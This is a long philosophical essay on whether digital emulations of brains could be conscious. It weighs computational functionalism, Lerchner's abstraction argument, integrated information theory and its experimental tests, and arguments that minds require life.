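Suppose a logic gate outputs 5 volts when both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If 5 volts means 0, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. The gate is physically the same in both cases, so if someone's experience depended on whether a gate in their emulation was computing AND or OR, an engineer could alter the experience by relabelling the circuit diagram.

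Bishop and Nasuto concede in a footnote that larger circuits allow fewer consistent readings. The standard circuit for adding three binary digits, for instance, is an adder whether a high signal means 1 or 0, although the numbers it adds are different. When two of its inputs are high and one is low, its "twos" output is high and its "ones" output is low. If high means 1, the circuit has added 1, 1 and 0 and got 10, which is binary for two. If high means 0, it has added 0, 0 and 1 and got 01, which is one. Both sums are correct, and the same holds for every other combination of inputs.

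An observer could choose a less orderly reading than a simple swap, and Bishop and Nasuto maintain that what a circuit computes always depends partly on the chosen reading. They also give a different kind of example, a chess program connected to a strip of coloured lights in an art installation, with one lamp for each square and a colour for each piece. They argue that only the way people use the program determines whether it is playing chess or running a light show.

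Putnam gave an extreme version of this kind of argument in 1988, after turning against functionalism. Suppose that a run of some program passes through four states, A, B, A and C. A rock also passes through four states in four seconds, since its temperature drifts and its atoms move. If we call the rock's first and third states A, its second B and its fourth C, then the rock has run the program. As Bishop and Nasuto explain, Bishop used this idea in his Dancing with Pixies argument against conscious programs. If running the right program were enough for consciousness, then rocks, clouds and the economy would be conscious, which very few people are willing to believe.

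### What relabelling leaves alone

David Chalmers, a philosopher who thinks that the right computation could give rise to a mind, answered Putnam in papers published in 1994 and 1996. He argued that a system does not implement a program just because its states can be matched, after the event, to one run of it. A program also specifies what would happen with other inputs and from other states. If the program would have gone to state D on a different input, then a system that implements it would have gone to the corresponding physical state, and nothing about the rock guarantees that it would have done so.

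Chalmers found that this condition alone was too weak, since almost any object with a reliable clock inside it would count as running a simple program that takes no input. He therefore also required that the separate parts of a program's state correspond to separate parts of the physical system, and that those physical parts affect one another as the program specifies. An emulation has billions of such parts, so a physical system is very unlikely to meet this requirement by accident.

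On this account, it is not a problem that the gate can be read as either AND or OR. Whichever label an observer uses, the output is at 5 volts when both inputs are, and lowering either input lowers the output. AND and OR are two names for the same set of physical dependencies. A functionalist who follows Chalmers ties consciousness to those dependencies, which relabeling doesn't change.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* develops this answer with a machine small enough to check by hand. It has two memory cells, x and y, each containing 0 or 1. At each step, the machine receives 0 or 1 as input, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if the old value of x differs from the input and 0 otherwise. Only x is visible from outside. If both cells start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0 and 0, the visible values, including the starting one, are 0, 0, 1 and 0.

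A recording that plays back 0, 0, 1, 0 looks exactly like the machine. But if somebody sets y to 1 at the start, the machine displays 0, 1, 1, 1. The recording has no y to change and would still play 0, 0, 1, 0. A table that lists the correct output for every possible series of inputs is better than the recording because it responds correctly when the inputs change. It still has no cell that does what y does, unless an interpreter picks out some entries and calls them y.

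The paper uses such cases to separate three relations that people often confuse. One system simulates another if somebody interprets its states as standing for the other's. It implements a computation if its states change as the computation requires, across the whole range of inputs. It intrinsically realizes the computation if, in addition, those states are real differences within the system that affect how it responds to interference. According to the paper, only intrinsic realization matters for consciousness. A film of a working brain doesn't have it because interfering with one frame does not change the next, and neither does a stored file of somebody's connectome, a map of their neurons and synapses, because nothing happens in the file.

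This answers Putnam's argument that even a rock implements every finite automaton. It also explains how the same computer could simulate a brain, because its programmers interpret it that way, and also realize the brain's organization.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy*, published in March 2026, revives the argument about observers and goes further. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) reported 28,304 downloads within six weeks, an unusually large number for a work of philosophy. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but states that the views are his own. He thinks earlier critics such as Searle relied too much on the feeling that something is missing from a bizarre case. He tries instead to show that computation is the wrong kind of thing to produce experience.

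Lerchner begins with the usual definition of implementation. A device goes from one physical state, p, to another, p′. A program goes from one abstract state, A, to another, A′. The device implements the program if there is a mapping f such that f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′. In Lerchner's view, the physical states are in the machine, but the abstract states are concepts, such as red, which an agent can form only by having experiences and extracting what they have in common. He takes the mapping to be an association in the same agent's mind. He calls this agent the mapmaker, and he means the whole organism, not a little observer inside the brain.

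Lerchner agrees that a transistor can settle at a stable 5 volts without any help, as engineers might point out, and he calls this discretization. He distinguishes it from alphabetization, which is treating a whole range of voltages as one symbol from a fixed set, such as 0 and 1. He thinks that physics can produce discretization but that alphabetization requires a mapmaker. The same series of voltages could stand for a melody, the melody played backwards or a stream of share prices, and nothing in the voltages determines which.

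From this he concludes that functionalists have the order of explanation backwards. They think physics gives rise to computation, which gives rise to consciousness. On his account, physics gives rise to consciousness, conscious beings form concepts, and only then can they set up computations by assigning symbols to those concepts. A program therefore can't produce the first experiencing subject, because nothing counts as a program until such a subject exists. It can simulate experience by moving symbols around in a way that tracks relations between concepts, but to instantiate experience, a system would have to reproduce the physical process itself.

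His other main argument is about causes. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because something hurts, and it would switch the same way if its symbols referred to nothing. Lerchner infers that the meaning of the symbols never affects what the machine does. But experience does have effects, he argues, since a person says "I am in pain" because of the pain. Assuming that only physical causes can move the air in someone's throat, he concludes that pain must be a physical state and not an abstract one.

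Lerchner gives a similar answer to the robot reply. A robot's sensors turn heat or light into voltages, a converter turns the voltages into numbers, the program works on the numbers, and motors turn the results into movement. He grants that this can connect the symbols to things in the world, but not that it makes the robot a subject of experience, any more than live readings from the atmosphere turn a weather model into the atmosphere.

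Anil Seth and Ned Block have recently argued that consciousness may depend on the processes that keep organisms alive. Lerchner doesn't think a conscious machine would have to be alive. He regards their view as an empirical claim that his argument doesn't rely on.

### The replies to Lerchner

According to PPC Land, at least five manuscripts citing the paper were in circulation by late April 2026. In one of them, Alex Bogdan objects that Lerchner treats having a concept as if it already required consciousness, which nearly settles the matter by definition. The objection is a good one. Lerchner considers programs that sort images into groups without being told what the groups are, and so seem to form concepts by themselves. He replies that such a program finds only a dense region in a space of numbers, because it has no experience of red to hold the group together. That follows if concepts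 require experience, but he gives someone who doubts that premise no reason to accept it.

In another of the manuscripts, Seraphina Astra accuses Lerchner of arguing in a circle. Bishop and Nasuto defend him by citing Ganesh, who argues that the apparent evidence for computational functionalism is itself circular, because people count artificial systems as conscious only because they have already assumed that the right computation is enough. This is a reasonable complaint about functionalists, who have no independent way of checking whether a machine is conscious. But it doesn't show that Lerchner's argument avoids circularity, since both positions could be circular.

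A functionalist can also accept most of what Lerchner says about symbols and deny that it matters. Lerchner points out that a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts inside a chip is physically real but makes no difference to the computation, and he says this is because a mapmaker has grouped the two voltages together. But the next transistor in the circuit also responds to both voltages in the same way, and it would do so even if there were no engineers. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* offers a test for whether such a grouping belongs to the system. The group the system is in now, together with any input or interference, must determine which group it will be in next, and a working chip can meet this condition without an observer.

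The functionalist therefore needs discretization and a pattern of causes, and Lerchner attributes both to physics. The examples of the melody and the share prices show that the voltages have no fixed meaning, but a functionalist can accept that, just as they can accept the point about the label "Wilkins".

Lerchner anticipates this argument in the work of Gualtiero Piccinini, who defines computation by how the parts of a mechanism are organized, without mentioning meaning. Lerchner replies that someone still has to choose which physical states count as the mechanism's digits. Bishop and Nasuto agree, adding that a description that fits a mechanism very closely is still a description. But every description involves choices. A geographer has to decide where a mountain ends and a valley begins, yet the mountain doesn't depend on the geographer to exist. For the objection to work, Lerchner's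 defenders need to show that computational organization depends on a describer in some way that mountains don't.

The argument about causes has a more direct problem. A neuron, too, fires when the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold, and a physiologist could explain each firing without mentioning pain. If this showed that the chip feels nothing, it would show the same about the brain. Lerchner would answer that in the brain the physical process is the pain, so the pain causes whatever that process causes, but a functionalist could say the same about the process in the chip.

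### What each side still has to show

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* proves that if experience depends only on organization, any system with the same intrinsic organization as a conscious brain has the same conscious properties. As the paper acknowledges, this follows almost immediately from its definitions. The difficult part is establishing that experience depends only on organization, which functionalists have yet to do.

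They also have to say at what level of detail the organization counts. One could divide a computer running an emulation into transistors or into simulated neurons, and both divisions might pass the test for belonging to the system. The paper leaves open which division matters and allows that both might. Even a perfectly accurate emulation may have the wrong organization, because an ordinary processor handles simulated neurons a few at a time, fetching their values from memory and writing back new ones. One would need a further argument to show that the simulated neurons are acting on one another, as real ones do, rather than the processor acting on all of them.

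Lerchner and his defenders have to identify the physical process that experience requires. He says he can settle whether programs are conscious without a theory of consciousness, but his argument shows at most that a program would not make a chip conscious, and the chip might be conscious for another reason. Different currents flow through a chip when it runs an emulation than when it is idle or calculating a payroll. To rule out experience in the chip, he would have to know that those currents are the wrong kind, which requires knowing what the right kind is. Bishop and Nasuto propose that consciousness depends on the metabolism by which a living body continually rebuilds itself. Under integrated information theory, it depends on the cause-and-effect structure of the hardware.

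## Two circuits that behave alike but differ in integrated information

Searle argued that a mind needs certain causal powers but did not say what they are. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, gives a formula for them. According to Tononi, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a single whole. This quantity, called integrated information, can be calculated from the wiring of a very small system, and two circuits that respond identically to every input can have different amounts of it. IIT therefore gives critics of uploading a reason to say that a digital emulation would have no mind, even if minds do not have to be alive.

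### From experience to wiring

Most scientists who study consciousness look for brain activity that accompanies experience. Tononi starts with experience itself and asks what every experience has in common. Besides the fact that experience exists, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) lists five such properties: every experience exists for the one who has it and is specific, unified, definite and structured. The theory turns each property into a requirement for any physical system that produces experience. For example, you see the left and right sides of a room in a single experience, so whatever produces that experience must work as a whole that can't be divided into independent parts.

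The requirements concern cause-effect power, which is the ability to affect things and be affected by them. According to IIT, an experience is identical to the cause-effect structure of the system that has it, meaning the whole pattern of causes and effects that the system's parts, alone and in groups, have within it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that the integration must be physical and not merely functional.

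Phi measures how far a whole system specifies causes and effects that its parts do not. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, distinguish two quantities that people often call by this name. System integrated information, written φs, determines which physical systems are conscious at all. Structure integrated information, written Φ, gives the amount of consciousness in a system that has some. In what follows, "phi" means φs. Roughly, the calculation goes like this:

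1. Divide the system into units that are each either on or off, and find out what every unit will do next from every possible state of the system.
2. Take the system's present state and work out how much it specifies about the system's state one step earlier and one step later.
3. Cut the connections from some units to others, replace the missing signals with random noise, and work out how much the present state still specifies.
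4. Repeat this for every way of dividing the system, and find the division that makes the least difference. Phi is the information lost there, so it is zero if some division loses nothing.
5. Do the same for every other set of units that overlaps with this one. Only the set with the highest phi is conscious, and IIT calls it a complex.

### A loop and a chain

Two tiny circuits show why wiring matters. One, called the loop, has three units, A, B and C, which all update at the same time. A becomes 1 if B and C differ, and 0 if they match. B becomes 1 if A and the input differ, and 0 if they match. C copies A. The output is A.

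The other circuit, the chain, has only two units. U copies the input, V copies U, and the output is V. The chain is feed-forward, meaning that signals never return to a unit they have already passed. The table shows what happens when every unit starts at 0 and the inputs are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.

| Step | Input | Loop: A, B, C | Chain: U, V | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
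| 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both circuits repeat each input two steps later, whatever the inputs are. In the loop, A's old value reaches both B and C, so it cancels out when A compares them, leaving only the input.

The chain has a phi of zero. V never affects U, so blocking all influence from V to U would change nothing. In the loop, every unit affects every other, directly or through a third, so any way of dividing the loop cuts a working connection. Suppose all three units and the input are at 0. The intact loop will certainly stay at 0. If random noise replaces the signal from A to B, B is as likely to become 1 as 0, and replacing any of the other signals with noise has a similar effect. The loop's phi is therefore above zero, and IIT implies that the loop has a tiny amount of consciousness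 and the chain has none.

Circuits can match more closely than this and still differ in phi. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes three systems of three units each that go through the same cycle of eight overall states. They move to the next state when the input is 1 and stay in the same state when it is 0. Because their units are connected differently, they have different cause-effect structures. One of them has a phi of zero as a whole and splits into two smaller complexes.

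### The computer that simulates a circuit

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied IIT to a computer running a simulation. Their team included Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, one of the theory's best-known supporters. They examined pairs of systems made of simple on-off units, where one system was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other exactly. They found that the two systems could be functionally equivalent without being equivalent in experience, regardless of what the simulated system did.

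*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a physical computer, whatever software it ran, would probably not form a single complex but would break up into many parts with no meaningful causal structure. This may be because loading a new program changes the contents of memory but not the wiring. If a computer simulated the loop, the values of A and B would be in memory cells that need not affect each other, since the processor does all the reading and writing.

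A functionalist might object that this analysis applies IIT to the wrong units. The theory allows a complex to consist of large units, each made of many small ones, if that gives a higher phi, so perhaps each simulated neuron could count as one large unit. But in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) require every large unit to be integrated itself. Otherwise, they argue, one could build an irreducible whole out of reducible components. A simulated neuron made of scattered memory cells that do not affect one another would not meet this requirement.

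This rule is consistent, but it is hard to see how anyone could learn it by examining their own experience. The same is true of the rule that only the set of units with the highest phi is conscious, which comes from the claim that every experience is definite. Barrett and colleagues think that claim is reasonable but admit that it is not obvious from introspection. Without this rule, the many small complexes in a computer would not prevent a larger system that overlaps with them from being conscious too.

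### What IIT implies for uploads

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, concluded that digital computers would "experience next to nothing" even if they ran faithful simulations of the human brain. If they are right, an upload on a conventional computer could talk about its childhood and beg its owners not to switch it off, but there would be nobody there to suffer. The representation claim would then be true of digital emulations, though for a quite different reason than Lerchner's.

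But IIT contradicts the life claim. According to *What we are is more than what we do*, a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its causal structure were similar enough to a natural brain's. The most plausible way to build one would be with neuromorphic hardware, whose circuits imitate neurons and their connections. But a chip called neuromorphic might still break up into separate parts, as an ordinary processor does, if it used one circuit to work out the behaviour of thousands of neurons in turn.

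This means two uploads of the same brain could say the same things while only one was conscious. Moving an upload from neuromorphic hardware to an ordinary server could end its experience without changing what it says.

Several limitations make the verdict on ordinary computers less certain. Findlay and colleagues analyzed a basic computer, not a modern processor running an emulation of a brain. Marshall and colleagues, who include some of the same people, conclude only that what computers do doesn't make them conscious, and leave open whether some might be conscious because of what they are. Calculating Φ also quickly becomes impossible as systems grow. Three on-off units have eight possible states, but 300 have more states than the observable universe has atoms. Barrett and colleagues say that nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system, and that it isn't well defined for one.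 The formula requires separate units with separate states, whereas the most successful theories in physics describe continuous fields.

IIT also implies, as *AI and Consciousness* points out, that engineers could easily design machines with as much consciousness as they liked. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson regarded this as a reason to reject the theory. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he recalls arguing that, under IIT, a simple error-correcting circuit would be vastly more conscious than a person if it were big enough. Tononi sent him a 14-page rebuttal. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, defends the general strategy of accepting such results. She argues that any complete theory will imply that some very simple system is conscious, and that adding a minimum size just to avoid this would be unscientific. Her argument is fair for a circuit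 with a trace of experience, but less convincing for one that is supposed to be more conscious than any human being, because our confidence that people are more conscious than error-correcting circuits is stronger than any evidence for the formula.

### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues published the best-known argument against IIT, called the unfolding argument because it involves turning a circuit with loops into one without them. Scientists test theories of consciousness by comparing their predictions with what people say and do. But *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) explains that a feed-forward system with zero phi can perfectly reproduce the input and output of any system with feedback and a phi above zero. A feed-forward system of fixed length can remember inputs for only a limited time, but in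 principle engineers could make it long enough to match a human lifetime. The original and its replacement would then give the same answers in every experiment, even when asked whether they were conscious. According to IIT, only the original would be conscious, and no behavioural test could show whether that was right.

Someone who inspected the two systems could see that only one had loops, but not whether loops matter for consciousness. Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel later extended the argument to other theories on which consciousness depends on a system's mechanism.

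Albantakis replies that the argument leaves out first-person experience. Healthy adults know that they are conscious, so they can check their reports against their experience, which the unfolded system could not do. Albantakis therefore thinks researchers should test IIT on people before applying it to machines. Marshall and colleagues likewise say that confidence in a verdict about machines should depend on how well the theory does in humans.

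This reply shows that evidence from humans can count for or against IIT, but it does not help much with uploads. Human brains have both the loops and the function, so a theory based on loops and a theory based on function could both explain everything we learn about brains and still imply different things about a computer that has only the function. We would then have to choose between the theories by judging which gives the better explanation, not by observing the upload.

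Many functionalists have the same problem. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, for example, rules out the table of correct outputs, however well it behaves. Anyone who thinks a system's internal workings matter has to accept that two systems could behave identically but differ in experience. The unfolding argument is a special problem for IIT only if behaviour is all that matters, which few people on either side of the uploading debate believe.

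### The test against global workspace theory

IIT has support from studies of the human brain. Researchers have stimulated people's brains with magnetic pulses and recorded the electrical response. In awake people, the response is varied and spreads widely across the cortex. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it is more uniform and stays near the stimulated site. Doctors now use a measure based on this difference to assess brain-injured patients. Albantakis adds that IIT explains why the cerebellum contributes nothing to experience despite having more neurons than the cortex, since its wiring is modular and mostly feed-forward.

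Barrett and colleagues accept that the magnetic-pulse results are encouraging but distinguish weak IIT from strong IIT. Weak IIT is the claim that integrated information helps to explain consciousness in particular experimental settings. Strong IIT is the claim that consciousness everywhere is identical to the structure that the formula describes. The results fit weak IIT just as well as strong IIT, and arguably fit rival theories too. The claim that uploads on ordinary computers would not be conscious depends on strong IIT.

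Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a network of brain areas broadcasts it widely. If broadcasting is enough in any medium, a good emulation of a brain could be conscious on an ordinary computer. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) compared this theory with IIT in a large experiment. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed in advance on what would count as failure. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

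The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown on a screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, recorded magnetic fields from the brains of 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34. IIT's supporters expected the important activity at the back of the cortex, and the other side expected it in the prefrontal cortex, at the front.

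| Question | IIT prediction | Workspace prediction | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what someone sees? | At the back, with nothing added by the front | At the front too | Both areas revealed the category of an image, but the front gave little or no information about which way a face was turned |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image | Short bursts when the image appears and disappears | Some sites at the back stayed active throughout, and the front responded when the image appeared but not as predicted when it disappeared |
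| Which areas work in step? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The front and the back, briefly | Links within the back were brief, and evidence for links with the front depended on the measure |

IIT did better on the questions about location and duration. Adding signals from the front of the brain never helped the researchers tell what someone was looking at, though they had agreed that this result was not critical for IIT. The evidence for lasting activity was weak, because only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long an image stayed on the screen, and information about the direction of a face faded after half a second even when the face was still on the screen.

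The failure to find lasting links was worse for IIT, because in that theory experience depends on how parts of a system affect one another. Ferrante and colleagues regard it as a substantial challenge. The evidence is limited, though, because the measure they had chosen in advance is sensitive to noise, and when they used another, their electrode data on links to early visual areas came from only four patients. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that neither theory's central prediction held up fully and that the researchers declined to name a winner. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, have since set out plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

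None of these results shows whether an upload on a computer would be conscious. Ferrante and colleagues explain that they tested where in the brain each theory places consciousness because IIT's mathematical core is hard to test directly. Supporters of IIT could change their minds about the brain areas and still keep the formula and the view of computers that follows from it.

Some critics call IIT pseudoscience. In 2025, a group that signed itself IIT-Concerned and a group led by Tononi published opposing papers about the theory's scientific status. The label seems too harsh, because IIT's supporters agreed in advance to tests that the theory could fail, and it did partly fail them. They are also testing the unusual prediction that silent neurons can contribute to an experience if they are able to fire. The critics have a better case against the formula as a universal law, because nobody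 has yet found a way to check it in a machine. Someone deciding whether to have their brain scanned would be relying on that law.

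## Whether a simulated cell is alive, and whether minds need life

The claim that minds need life counts against replicas in silicon or software only if those replicas are not alive. In the late 1980s and 1990s, researchers in the field of artificial life argued about whether such replicas are alive, even though it seems obvious that they are not. This question is easier than the one about minds, because being alive doesn't depend on a private experience that outsiders can't check.

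### Could a program be alive?

Christopher Langton, the computer scientist who named the field of artificial life, organized its first workshop at Los Alamos in 1987. He thought that life depends on how parts are organized, not on what they are made of. He argued that if programmers gave artificial parts the roles that molecules play in a cell, the parts would still be artificial but the process would be genuine life.

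One of Langton's examples was Boids, a program by Craig Reynolds. Each simulated bird steers away from neighbours that are too close, matches the direction of those nearby and moves towards the middle of the group. The birds form a flock that splits around obstacles and joins up again. Langton granted that these were not birds but thought their flocking was real. This is plausible, because a flock is just a group that moves in a certain way. But the example doesn't show that being alive is like flocking rather than like being a bird.

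Howard Pattee, a theoretical biologist, disagreed with Langton in the workshop's proceedings. He distinguished simulating life from realizing, or instantiating, it, and argued that making a simulation more accurate does not bring it closer to being a realization. For example, a flight simulator can reproduce an airliner's handling almost perfectly without flying, while a paper plane flies even though it is a poor likeness of an airliner.

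A few years later, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a similar objection. He was willing to believe in synthetic life, made of unfamiliar materials but interacting with the world as organisms do. But he considered virtual life, which exists only in a program, to be a set of symbols that people can interpret as an organism, no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot.

Langton's side had better examples than Boids. Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote Tierra, in which short pieces of code copy themselves, sometimes with random errors, and compete for computer memory and processing time. Ray started with a single self-copying program, and parasites soon appeared, which were shorter programs that used their neighbours' instructions to copy themselves. The programs actually make copies, and those that copy themselves faster become more common, so Tierra doesn't just simulate evolution.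 If evolving by natural selection is enough for life, Ray's programs were alive. A definition often associated with NASA excludes them by requiring a living thing to be a chemical system, but that settles the question without an argument.

### A bacterium on two graphics processors

One bacterium, JCVI-syn3A, now exists in both of Harnad's forms. To make it, the J. Craig Venter Institute cut a bacterium's genome down to little more than what it needs to grow and divide, built the new genome in the laboratory and put it into a cell. JCVI-syn3A has 493 genes, according to *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* (Thornburg, Melo and colleagues, 2019). Of the 452 that code for proteins, 143 serve metabolism and 212 handle genetic information. People designed the bacterium's genome, yet nobody doubts that it is alive.

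The virtual form is a computer model built at the University of Illinois. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated the bacterium's whole life cycle in space and time, including metabolism, growth, the copying of DNA and division into two cells. No single method could handle all of this, so they linked several. One tracks the chromosome's movement, another tracks proteins and RNA as they drift through the cell and react, and a third calculates the metabolism. The methods exchange results as they run, so if the simulated metabolism makes too few building blocks for DNA, for instance, the simulated chromosome is copied more slowly.

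Yates (2026) reports in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* that the average simulated cell cycle was within two minutes of a real cell's 105 minutes. The model also reproduces the number of ribosomes, which build proteins, and how long RNA molecules last. Its chemistry is partly random, so no two simulated cells are exactly alike.

The simulation's accuracy has limits. The team averaged the movements of individual molecules instead of tracking every atom. ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* explains that the model leaves out clusters of ribosomes working on the same strand of RNA, so it makes too little of some large proteins. Nobody knows how the real cell separates its two chromosomes, so the team added an artificial force to push them apart. They also used imaging data to constrain the cell's growth and refined the model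 against experiments, so the close match in timing is not an independent prediction.

Computing one cycle takes up to six days on two graphics processors, one of them reserved for the chromosome, so the simulated cell runs about 80 times slower than the real one. The 50 cycles in the main analysis took about 15,000 hours of processor time. Each cycle was a separate run, so none of the simulated cells descended from another. This illustrates Pattee's point, because the simulated bacterium is far more lifelike than Ray's crude programs but doesn't reproduce or evolve as they do.

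### What happens when the sugar runs out

Langton could reply that the simulated cell does metabolize, since it uses up simulated sugar to build a simulated membrane. But suppose researchers take the sugar away from both cells. The living one runs out of energy, stops maintaining its membrane and falls apart. In the model, the numbers that stand for energy go down and the simulated cell stops growing, but the computer that stores those numbers works as well as before. If they cut the computer's electricity instead, the simulated cell vanishes, however much simulated sugar it has left.

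A living cell's metabolism keeps the cell in existence, but a simulated cell's metabolism does nothing to maintain the computer running it, which depends on a power station and technicians. If keeping oneself going is part of being alive, as most accounts of life assume, the simulated cell is not alive, and a more accurate simulation would not change that.

An upload on an ordinary computer would not be alive either, because it would not maintain its own hardware. Step 5 of the sculpture argument, that silicon and software have no life, is therefore true of the uploads that most people imagine. But a chess program can find checkmates without maintaining its hardware. Defenders of the life claim have to show that a mind, unlike a game of chess, can exist only in something that maintains itself.

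### From self-production to minds

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this kind of self-maintenance autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes the components that carry out those processes, along with a boundary that holds the components together. In a cell, enzymes help make the membrane, which keeps them from drifting away. A car factory is not autopoietic because it doesn't make its own parts.

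In 1974, Maturana, Varela and Ricardo Uribe illustrated the idea with a computer model. A catalyst on a grid turned loose particles into links, which joined into a closed chain around it. When a link decayed, a new one could fill the gap. But they equated life with autopoiesis in physical space, a definition that excludes simulations.

The philosopher Evan Thompson, who had worked with Varela, connected autopoiesis to the mind in his 2007 book *Mind in Life*. A bacterium swims towards sugar, and sugar is food only because the bacterium needs it to keep going. Some things are therefore good for the bacterium and others bad, regardless of what any observer thinks, and Thompson sees the beginnings of mind in this. The sculpture argument needs a reason why a living thing has a point of view and a statue does not, and Thompson provides one. But having needs isn't the same as having feelings. An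 oak needs water, and few people believe it suffers in a drought. If an oak can have needs without experience, we also have to ask whether something with no needs could have experiences.

### Seth on feeling and staying alive

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, a January 2026 essay in Noema magazine, the neuroscientist Anil Seth tries to connect life to experience more directly. He defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things that computation alone does not reproduce. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects its wrong guesses. On this theory, when you look at a coffee cup, you see your brain's best guess about it.

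The brain also guesses at conditions inside the body, such as heart rate and blood oxygen. These guesses help it regulate the body, because a brain that can predict a fall in oxygen can act to prevent it. Seth thinks that emotions and moods come from these predictions, which would explain why they feel good or bad, since they concern how well the body is doing. He argues that the regulation goes all the way down to the metabolism of individual cells, where nobody can separate the process from the material that carries it out. A program might compute the same predictions, but it would leave out the living process.

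Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument for this and that it is a minority view. He doesn't rule out artificial consciousness. He is more worried about brain-like tissue grown from stem cells than about the next language model.

Seth's account explains a good deal about why feelings are as they are, but it does not show that experience stops where life stops. Some hospital patients remain awake while a machine outside the body puts oxygen into their blood, so a brain can be conscious while a machine does part of its regulating. Seth would have to answer that the patients' brain cells are still alive and regulating themselves. But so are liver cells, and nobody thinks a liver feels anything. He would presumably say that experience requires both living cells and a brain that makes predictions about the body. He would then need to explain what the life of the cells adds to the predictions.

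Seth also points out that everything most people agree is conscious is alive. This is true, but as far as we know, all living things descend from a common ancestor, so our examples all come from one family. They also all contain carbon and water. Seth gives the best reply in the same essay, where he warns against assuming that intelligent machines must be conscious. That intelligence and consciousness go together in humans, he writes, "doesn't mean that they go together in general". The same caution applies to concluding that consciousness requires life because the two go together in the examples we have.

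He also argues that a program can pause and resume because an algorithm specifies only the order of its steps, whereas living things decay if they stop, and experience seems to flow without gaps. The simulated bacterium, which runs 80 times slower than a living one, shows that a program doesn't have to match the speed of what it simulates. But if an emulation and its simulated surroundings slowed down together, nothing in the emulation's memories or reports would reveal it. People notice the flow of experience from the inside, and that doesn't tell us how fast the underlying process has to run.

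Finally, Seth sees a contradiction in the hopes of people who want to upload themselves. He argues that if uploading needs a very detailed model of the brain, then something other than computation probably matters, and the model will not contain you any more than a computer simulating weather contains a hailstorm. This doesn't follow, because engineers may want a detailed scan without believing that every detail is part of the mind. They may not know which details matter, just as someone copying a page in a script they can't read has to reproduce every stroke because they don't know which ones distinguish the letters.

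### Could a machine keep itself going?

In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) make a much stronger claim than Seth. They ask readers to imagine one plug that can power either an AI that begs for its life or the incubator of a silent premature baby. Almost everyone would save the baby, and Bekkers and Ciaunica conclude that being able to talk about fear is the wrong test for having a mind.

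Bekkers and Ciaunica base their own test on a theory they call Biological Idealism. They hold that experience is fundamental and that physical things are how reality looks from a subject's point of view, whereas most scientists assume that matter came first and some of it later became conscious. They compare reality to an ocean, in which a subject is like a whirlpool that maintains its own shape and a stone or a computer is like a ripple with no boundary between it and the surrounding water. They argue that only autopoiesis can maintain a subject's boundary in a world where everything tends to decay, so every subject must be alive, and they call mind uploading incoherent.

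Much of this depends on how they define "consciousness". They use the word for the process of living through things, which continues even in dreamless sleep, and not for the felt quality of experience. They compare the process to a pool and the felt quality to waves on it. If a machine had felt experiences without being alive, they say, we would need another word for them. But people who wonder whether an upload could suffer are asking about felt experiences, whatever we call them. The definition also seems to make the living JCVI-syn3A a conscious subject, since it maintains itself, and that is hard to accept about a bacterium with 493 genes.

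The most natural reply to both Seth and Biological Idealism is that engineers might build a machine that maintains itself, like the silicon organism imagined earlier. Bekkers and Ciaunica allow for this in principle, since they describe their criterion as neutral about materials and say only that AI "happens, at present, not to meet it". They consider the objection that AI systems already grow through training and that data centres have a kind of metabolism because they consume energy. They answer that training adjusts numbers on unchanged hardware, and that a data centre neither makes its own parts nor has any stake in whether its programs survive. This is correct about present machines. But if a self-producing machine could be a subject, then uploading into one is coherent, though such a machine is far beyond what anyone can build.

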